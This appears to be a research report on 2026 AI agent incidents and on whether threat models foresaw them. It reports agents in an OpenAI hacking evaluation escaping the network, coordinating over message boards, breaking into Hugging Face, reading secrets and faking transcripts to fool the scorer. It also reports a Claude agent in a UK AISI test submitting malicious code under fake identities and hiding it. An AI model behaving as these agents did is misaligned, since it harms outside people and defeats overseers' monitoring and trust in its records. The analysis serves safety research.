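No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Time may explain part of the difference. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board, and agents probably work longest on tasks they can't finish.

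Many of these tasks are probably impossible by accident, because it is hard to tell whether a given flaw can be exploited. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's developers that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. That is more than the 22% that no model has solved, possibly because models obtained some flags by another route and OpenAI counted those tasks as solved.

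On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

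An analyst who expected agents to steal answers would have focused on keeping the answers secret, which would have done little here. Removing tasks that nobody had solved would probably have helped more, but researchers would have lost the hardest part of the test.

The agents worried about a check that may not have existed. According to the July system card, a task counts as solved only if an AI judge confirms that the model exploited the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's setup did not include this judge, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed. The card may describe different runs, but if it describes the same setup, its readers were relying on a control that was missing.

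Agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained at least one faked tool call, in which the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the altered transcripts came from OpenAI, and neither report explains how both statements can be true. Investigators depend on these records to reconstruct an incident, so a threat model for agents should not assume that transcripts are reliable.

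### The warnings before the break-in

Agents had been misusing the package server, Artifactory, for months. On 8 May, an agent in training couldn't reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and it tried unsuccessfully to get to the internet through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. OpenAI reconstructed much of this afterwards, but its staff and monitoring tools caught several signs at the time.

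| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a way through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
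| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory | They took the server offline, and over two days removed the shared credential and blocked the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Cyber tests resumed |

Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved only on 20 July, a day after an alert about its internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents had by then read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets,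 including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

The decision of 27 June is easier to understand because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so scanning a network could have looked like part of the work. But the responders had already worked out, before the break-in, that the agents were communicating and moving through the network, neither of which was part of the test.

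After the outage, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found but kept the design in which every run shared a server that could reach the internet. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board then, or didn't grasp its significance. So the responders of 27 June had described one of the central problems, but their description had not reached the people who needed it on 5 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios says more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

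### How far did OpenAI anticipate each link?

The table's cutoff is 11 July, when agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table relies partly on OpenAI's later statements about what it knew before that date.

| Link in the chain | Named | Described | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | Yes, by OpenAI's later account | Yes, after staff saw it happen | Yes, but only against known routes |
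| Separate runs cooperate | Yes, by responders in June | Yes, by the same responders | Not directly, though the rebuild erased the old messages |
| Agents find unknown flaws | Yes, in the July system card | Not in public for the test environment | In part, one flaw at a time |
| Agents cheat on tasks they can't solve | Yes | Yes, in the UK institute's test | Not in these runs |
| Agents attack another company | Not in public | Not in public | Only through limits on outbound traffic |
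| Agents falsify their transcripts | In part, as attempts to avoid expected checks | Not in public | Yes, if OpenAI's account of its logs is right |

Several links in the chain were described mainly because smaller versions had already happened, and we can't tell whether anyone at OpenAI had worked them out beforehand. The last column is the weakest. A rule to stop the test whenever agents get through a boundary, and to resume only after someone has explained how they did it, would have helped more than a longer list of threats.

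### Was it a rare coincidence?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal.

Each of these conditions was fairly common in OpenAI's research environment. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent. Message boards had appeared in May and June, and in July agents started two within about five hours. OpenAI reviewed one training run behind the internal model and found that agents probed systems outside their task more as training went on, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it.

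The numbers also give OpenAI some support. Only a small fraction of the agents running that week ever used the board, but of the 533 active on it around the time of the attack, more than 90% soon took part.

Other cases also make the combination look less unusual. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. By the end of July, OpenAI had also learned of incidents involving its models at two outside testers. None was as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

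OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its products would have caught much of this behavior. It had switched them off on purpose, because the test was meant to measure the most that the models could do. The evidence for this claim varies in quality:

- The classifiers that block dangerous requests would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work. That says little about the break-in, because the assigned task was itself to write an attack.
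- With the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, agents in a new version of the test attacked outside systems less than 1% as often. This is a large effect, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.
- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each of the runs tested.
- The system that now monitors agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

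The last point is the most useful and the most awkward for OpenAI, because monitoring an agent's reasoning does not make it worse at hacking, so the company could have done it without spoiling the test. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research runs. However, engineers who already know what happened have an advantage when testing whether a monitor would have caught it.

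### OpenAI's lesson for threat models

The August report's "central threat-model implication" is that organizations should stop assuming a sophisticated cyberattack needs constant human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by how much human attackers can attend to and coordinate. OpenAI adds that agents can combine weaknesses into an attack path that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately. In 2006, Hernan and colleagues gave much the same warning about combined systems.

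OpenAI then applies this lesson mostly to criminals and other attackers who may use groups of agents. That is sensible advice for other companies, but the more direct lesson for a company that tests such agents is to list the agent itself as an adversary, as *SideKernel* does.

OpenAI's new design allows for an agent having taken over any single container, service or machine, and it puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk runs. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack these defenses regularly. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June.

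### How much could outsiders check?

The METR and Redwood investigation is the best independent evidence about the agents' behavior, but OpenAI limited it to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Its scope excluded the May activity, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the warnings. OpenAI is therefore the main source on the matters most important for judging its foresight.

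Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They could not run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

The investigators needed that access because nobody could read so much text in six days. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying but are not confident that they would have. Their counts of agents and messages are probably about right, since they could trace messages back to the agents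 that wrote them. Their account of what the agents were trying to achieve depends more on Sol's summaries.

Cotra at first pictured the break-in much as OpenAI's first statement described it, with a few agents that had escaped and wanted the answers. She says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that even she was surprised by "how obsessively and in how much detail they think about the scorer". She compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them, so that they can replace it.

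Cotra thinks focusing only on securing test environments is a losing battle, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. The July repairs support her view, since agents found another way out within about a day of the restart. Her argument is weaker for simpler designs. A more capable agent will find more flaws in a package server, but they are much less useful if the server has no internet connection.

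### Volume and benchmarks

Shostack (2026), in *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, puts more weight on how OpenAI ran its tests. He argues that the company produced more output than its staff could examine and relied too much on benchmark scores. He cites news reports that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that employees struggle to keep up with the data. In his view, a team in that position ends up checking the score and not how the model got it. He also criticizes accounts of the incident that give the models human motives.

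Shostack wrote most of this before the August reports, and some of it needs correcting. He thought the agents' apparent goal was to steal the benchmark's answers. He also suggested that their notes might just be reminders to themselves, and objected to calling them messages to future versions of the model. The July notes were plainly messages to other agents. But he was partly right about how the habit began, because OpenAI found that agents in training often wrote notes as a form of memory, and other agents then came across them.

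His point about volume has held up well. It helps explain why agents could exchange 70,000 messages without anyone stopping them, and investigators had the same difficulty reading the transcripts. But it doesn't explain the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, when the monitoring had already flagged the important event each time, and people at OpenAI had looked at it and let the tests go ahead.

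## Did AI developers' risk reports foresee how their agents misbehaved?

OpenAI's July system card did not list the company's own model as a possible cyberattacker, but since October 2025 Anthropic has published threat models in which its own models are the source of harm. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic now plans to publish such a report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks.

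Of all published threat models, AI developers' risk reports should be the most likely to have anticipated misaligned agents. They can also be compared with real events, because Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, and sent the police a false tip.

### Eight pathways to a catastrophe

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers a model that has powerful access inside an organization, perhaps because it writes much of the critical code. Without anyone telling it to, the model uses that access to tamper with the organization's systems or decisions. Anthropic includes only tampering that raises the likelihood of a future catastrophe, such as an existential threat or the destabilization of global systems. It gives priority to cases that would raise that likelihood by half or more, for example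 from 2% to 3%.

Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen:

| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Put less than its full effort into safety research, across many tasks |
| Targeted sabotage | Undermine particular safety research projects |
| Code backdoors | Leave hidden openings in code that help future misaligned models |
| Poisoned training data | Tamper with the data that future models learn from |
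| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to outside computers and operate there |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running undetected inside its developer's systems |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Undermine research at another well-resourced AI company |
| Sabotage in governments | Undermine decisions inside a major government |

This is far more specific than the mentions of misalignment in the product threat models discussed earlier. For most of these pathways, an engineer could work out what to monitor.

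The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), keeps the same eight. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Its coverage ends on 15 July, about a month before publication. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. The objection has some force here because the UK AI Security Institute's test went wrong ten days after the cutoff.

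### Why Anthropic rated the risk as low

In its August report, Anthropic considers how likely each kind of misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely it is that safeguards would fail to prevent that harm. The overall risk is roughly the product of these three, so one low value can keep it low.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm without safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
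|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, only in certain situations | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment across a wide range of situations, but that is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed it.

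The argument about safeguards also depends on Anthropic's expectation that a harmful model would make many attempts, often in places the company monitors, so that staff would catch at least one and respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes ten independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of being monitored and, if monitored, a 20% chance of being caught. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, compared with 10% if the model needs only one attempt. Anthropic (2025) had already conceded in its pilot report that its evidence was less reassuring about harm from one-off actions than about harm from plans that require long, reliable work and evasion.

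Anthropic also claims that any pathways missing from its list add little risk. Its support is essentially that its staff thought carefully and found no other important pathways. Few threat modelers could offer stronger support, but the student teams in the classroom study of STRIDE seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

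### METR's review

METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic's rating but not with much of its reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

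They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So readers of only the public version would probably have been too reassured.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement with the report will also soon be out of date, because it relies on limited capability, and that reason weakens as models improve.

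METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with a focus on rogue deployments. Because an outside evaluator wrote it, the report doesn't show what Google, Meta and OpenAI had written down themselves. But OpenAI had taken part in an exercise about rogue agents inside AI companies a few months before its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

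### A security test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, agents were supposed to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI had given them real internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

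One agent, running Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

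AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions AISI counted came from a single long effort by one agent, so the 21% does not measure how often serious attacks occurred.

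Another part of the incident resembles the events at OpenAI. An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. OpenAI had attributed its own agents' behavior to a rare combination of events, but within weeks a different developer's model had done something similar in another organization's tests.

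### Other incidents involving Claude

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had given them access by mistake.

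Anthropic found three of these cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as severe.

The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February risk report. Anthropic's staff wrote that report without knowing that the model had recently broken into a real system. Knowing might not have changed the rating, since the break-in was far from a catastrophe. But Anthropic's argument depends on noticing misbehavior, and nobody noticed the break-in for about seven months.

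On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported less serious cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

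In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

### Does any of this fit a listed pathway?

The malicious code resembles the code backdoors pathway but differs in purpose and target. That pathway covers backdoors that help future misaligned models, while the agent in AISI's test was trying to finish a hacking challenge. The agent also intended the code for a public project, not for the systems of an organization that had trusted the agent with its work. The fake identities and the messages to strangers match no pathway on the list.

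Self-exfiltration does not describe this behavior either. The agents acted on the internet, but AISI had deliberately given them access, and it reports that none tried to break out of the sandbox. The false tip went to a government website, but it would count as sabotage of a major government's decisions only under a very broad definition.

The February edition also has a section on "other pathways", and its general definition mentions exploiting security weaknesses. These passages qualify Anthropic for "named" at best, because nobody could have used them to plan a control for AISI's test.

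Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the research. This suggests that agents began to misbehave in other ways first. The listed pathways may still be realistic, because a few tests of older models can't rule them out.

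### The motive was finishing the task

In February, Anthropic gave three possible causes for sabotage. A model might pursue dangerous goals strategically and persistently, it might pursue them only in some situations, or it might make "more innocent mistakes" when the stakes are high. AISI concluded that the Mythos 5 agents acted as they did to complete their assigned task, which doesn't quite fit any of these causes. The task was a hacking challenge, which is not a dangerous goal in itself, and creating several fake identities is too deliberate to be an innocent mistake.

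Anthropic had noticed this motive before July. In an April update on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it reported "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", along with rare cases of active concealment by previous versions. It judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of seriously harmful actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed the summer's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said earlier system cards had described both problems.

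Anthropic had therefore named the motive but treated it as a minor flaw in the model's character. AISI's test showed how seriously an agent with the same flaw could misbehave when it had internet access and a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

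The motive affects which checks are useful. An audit for long-term goals could miss an agent that deceives people whenever a task seems impossible otherwise. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behavior in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, so a developer reading the card would have had little reason to expect attacks on strangers. The August risk report has a suitable category, misalignment that appears only in certain situations, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's test when it published the report.

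### Did the agent think it was all a simulation?

A defender of the model could say that it thought the people were part of the exercise. If so, it was confused about its surroundings and did not intend to harm anyone. AISI said in its first report that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in a simulated copy of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not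 lower the attack rate. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

These replays are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the model was right that the targets were simulated and might have detected this from clues it didn't mention. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behavior outside tests has improved. Still, a model that concluded for equally bad reasons that real people were simulated can't be trusted to tell the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other developers' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

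### Were tests with internet access in scope?

Anthropic's threat model is mainly about an AI model working inside an organization that relies on it. In AISI's test, the targets were outsiders who had never chosen to use Claude, rather than the organization running the model.

The August report describes safeguards that include sandboxing and monitoring during Anthropic's own training and evaluations. It also considers use outside Anthropic, which it regards as less likely than internal use to lead to catastrophic harm. If a model did attempt such harm outside Anthropic, the report considers mitigation only "somewhat likely". The test at AISI, a government institute, falls between these cases because Anthropic supplied the model and AISI chose the conditions. The usual filters were off and the model had internet access. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm.

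AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It had not anticipated that agents would use the connection against real people. It also had not told the agents to stay off outside systems or avoid deceiving anyone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

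Hindsight makes this look worse than it was, but AISI also had a public warning. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, and the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test began on 25 July. Four days is not long to redesign a test environment, but it might have been enough to suspend internet access, as Anthropic later did for its own evaluations.

### "These reports are about catastrophes"

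Anthropic could fairly answer that it never meant these reports to predict a false police tip. It says in the February edition that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that it addresses the others through its usage policy and other research. If a company listed every way an agent might embarrass it, the eight pathways would be hard to find among hundreds of trivial entries. It also makes sense for a report on catastrophic risks to concentrate on the most capable models, and Haiku 4.5, which submitted the tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

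This is a good answer for the tip, and it means the incidents don't refute the rating, because none of them came close to a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense. But the absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the rating. If the risk were 5% a year, which few people would call low, there would be a 95% chance of a year without one.

The answer is weaker for the break-ins and for AISI's test, because Anthropic treated the summer's incidents as evidence about catastrophic risk when it raised its rating. Its case for a low rating also depends on monitoring and response, and small incidents are the main practical test of both. In the January case, the wait was about seven months. A model attempting one of the eight pathways would presumably try harder to avoid detection than one that had been told it was in a simulation.

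## What share of recorded agent incidents fits the threat lists written before them?

Nobody appears to have measured this share. Several groups have matched incidents to OWASP's lists or to their own categories, but none seems to have taken a dated list and checked how many of the incidents after that date it covers. The closest attempts report that every incident fit, mainly because their rules count almost any incident as a match.

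### Studies that match incidents with lists

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) came closest to answering this question. They collected 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026 and compared them with OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. They excluded 36 records as out of scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in machines that don't use generative AI. Each of the other 451 received at least one of OWASP's ten codes, with an average of 2.14 codes per record.

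The coding rules help explain this result, because almost any harmful action that an agent takes through a tool fits one of two codes. A record counts as tool misuse if the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its privileges, and as rogue agents if the agent behaved harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorized scope.

OWASP published the list on 9 December 2025, after many of the events, some of which inspired it. Dropping the older events would still give 100%, because every in-scope record has a code. Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement between coders, because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels. Rules alone assigned the codes for 175 of the 451 records. Kumar and colleagues say the codes are useful for finding cases but do not validate the list, and they disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

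Other perfect scores have similar explanations. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) fits all 133 cases from its AI Incident Database sample into its own taxonomy. Two categories, "misuse" and "unreliable outputs", cover 88% of the cases. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an online index with more than 7,000 entries, links every entry to both OWASP lists, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's risk management framework.

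*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searches the AI Incident Database and the research literature for threats that ATLAS lacks. This approach is more demanding because it could show that ATLAS is incomplete. But the paper covers AI systems in general, so it does not give a percentage for agents.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, also let incidents fall outside the list. They had language models sort 6,639 incidents, mostly entries from software vulnerability databases, into 20 candidate risks for language-model applications, and report that 2,394 (36%) matched none. The paper contradicts this figure elsewhere by saying that its classifier never chose "out of scope", but a human reviewer put about 38% of a 1,200-incident sample in that category. Many of the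 unmatched incidents did not involve a language model, such as mistakes by facial recognition software, so 36% is not the share of relevant incidents that the list missed.

Coders often disagree about how to label an incident. When Lambros and Wilson sorted 46 agent incidents that OWASP's agent project had selected, they reproduced only 26% of the labels. *The CASE Framework* (2026) sorts incidents by the layer of control that failed, and its coders' optional secondary labels overlapped by only 17% on average.

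### Which incidents get collected

The result also depends on who collected the incidents. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) gathered 253 reports first published between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept the 199 that they could verify and in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. Two language models labeled each incident, and a third settled disagreements. The first two models' labels agreed fairly well, with kappa scores between 0.65 and 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and agreed most on whether there was an attacker.

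Researchers demonstrated 89 of the 199 incidents on real products, and 88 of these involved an attacker. Another 72 incidents caused harm in real use. Of those, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections.

The table shows the highest score that a list could get if it covered every attack and no accidents. The eight attack classes in Truong-Le and colleagues' list come close to this, because the researchers deliberately excluded ordinary model errors and hallucinations.

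| Incidents | With an attacker | Best possible fit |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (Wang, Alam and colleagues) | 88 of 89 | 99% |
| All eligible incidents (Wang, Alam and colleagues) | 109 of 199 | 55% |
| Harm in real use (Wang, Alam and colleagues) | 10 of 72 | 14% |
| Harm from actions of generative AI agents (Kumar and colleagues) | At most 47 of 81 | 58% |

The last two rows both count real harm, but one figure is 14% and the other is 58%. The most likely reason is that Wang, Alam and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent's owner was malicious, while Kumar and colleagues included criminals who use agents as tools. Wang, Alam and colleagues also put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group, and their collection runs nearly two months longer, at a time when accidents were becoming more common. They counted 13 incidents without an attacker in all of 2025 and 77 in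 the first ten months of 2026. Both ways of counting are defensible, but critics of attack-focused lists would naturally quote the lower figure and defenders would quote the higher one.

A threat list that covers only attacks would presumably fit none of the 44 cases so far in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR includes a case only if the agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention, so an honest mistake like the one at DataTalks.Club would not qualify. METR found 18 of the cases in its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes as well as how its models behave. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and it chose the most interesting cases from more than 100 solutions that it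 had judged to be cheating.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) search open sources for another narrow type of incident, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share.

OWASP's incident tracker relies partly on volunteers. In May 2026, the contributor ppcvote (2026) proposed adding three incidents involving agents that handle cryptocurrency, and pointed out that the tracker had no entries of that kind. OWASP's quarterly roundup for April to June 2026 covers only six selected cases.

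The AI Incident Database is broader: it counts alleged harms and near-harms as incidents and files harms that people only anticipate as "issues", according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some other definitions of an incident include harm that never happened.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, which had 1,505 incidents by June 2026, and AIAAIC, a similar repository with 2,249. They found 695 failures involving agents, though they define an agent loosely enough to include Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023.

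They also checked how far the two repositories overlap on incidents with "agent" in the title. Only six appeared in both, out of 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database. The fish-pond method from the studies of human analysts gives a total of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 such incidents. The two repositories had 30 between them, so they may be missing nearly half of the incidents they could have recorded. The true total is probably higher than 53, because both rely on press coverage and tend to pick up the same well-known stories.

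### Listed threats that nobody has tested

A threat list can also include threats that no one has shown to work. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and separated the threats that people have written about from the attacks that researchers have carried out against an agent. For the second group, they used 22 studies that had released code, data or other material. These studies mostly covered attacks through prompts, memory and tools, usually against a single agent. They gave less coverage to complex groups of agents, interactions between agents and people, and attacks that unfold over a long time.

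Baek and colleagues caution that these gaps may not hold beyond the studies they selected. But the Hugging Face break-in involved hundreds of agents working together over several days, the kind of situation those studies tested least. A company that prepared only for demonstrated threats would have had less reason to expect the break-in than one that took OWASP's whole list seriously.

### An illustrative tally

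We can test how much the scoring rules matter by comparing eight incidents from the preceding sections with an older threat list. The first version of OWASP's threat list for agents, with threats T1 to T15, dates from 17 February 2025 and predates all eight. We exclude EchoLeak because researchers had built the attack a month before that date. The eight incidents are well-known cases, not a random sample, so we can't generalize from the totals to agents as a whole.

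The tally uses only the threat titles, because OWASP may have reworded the descriptions when it revised the list in December 2025. An incident fits on a broad reading if a title could cover any part of it, and on a narrow reading only if a title describes the main failure.

A general list can only name a threat, because its writers don't know what systems readers will build. The last two columns therefore rely on what the operator had written or built before the incident, as far as outsiders can tell.

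| Incident | Named, broad reading | Named, narrow reading | Described by the operator | Acted on by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | T2 tool misuse | No | Unknown | Yes, but badly configured |
| Replit database, July 2025 | T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviors | Arguable | Unknown | In part, through rollback |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | T2 tool misuse | No | Unknown | In part, through a preview that the user skipped |
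| PocketOS, April 2026 | T3 privilege compromise | Arguable | Unknown | Only an instruction and an old backup |
| GPT-5.6 personal folders, July 2026 | T2 tool misuse | No | In part, in the system card | In part, through training |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | T13 rogue agents | Yes | In part, by responders in June | In part, against known routes |
| UK AISI test, July 2026 | T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviors | Yes | No, by its own account | Only general security monitoring |
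| Grok, August 2026 | T6 goal manipulation | Yes | Yes, in a report it received in June | Not effectively |

All eight incidents fit the list on the broad reading, while three fit on the narrow reading, or five if we accept both arguable cases. The share therefore ranges from 38% to 100% depending on how the list is read.

In the Replit case, the agent broke an explicit freeze and gave its user false information, but it isn't clear that it knew it was doing either. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task, which is close to privilege compromise, although "compromise" usually implies an attacker. Careful readers of the list could therefore score these cases differently.

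The share also depends on which documents count as part of the list. OWASP says that its threat list for agents leaves out general threats, and it refers readers to six other resources, including ATLAS and its own list for language-model applications. The language-model list already covered supply-chain attacks and excessive agency, which would cover Amazon Q and all the deletions. If we include it, all eight incidents fit even on the narrow reading. Including it is fair to OWASP, which told readers where to look, but less helpful for a team that downloaded only the list for agents.

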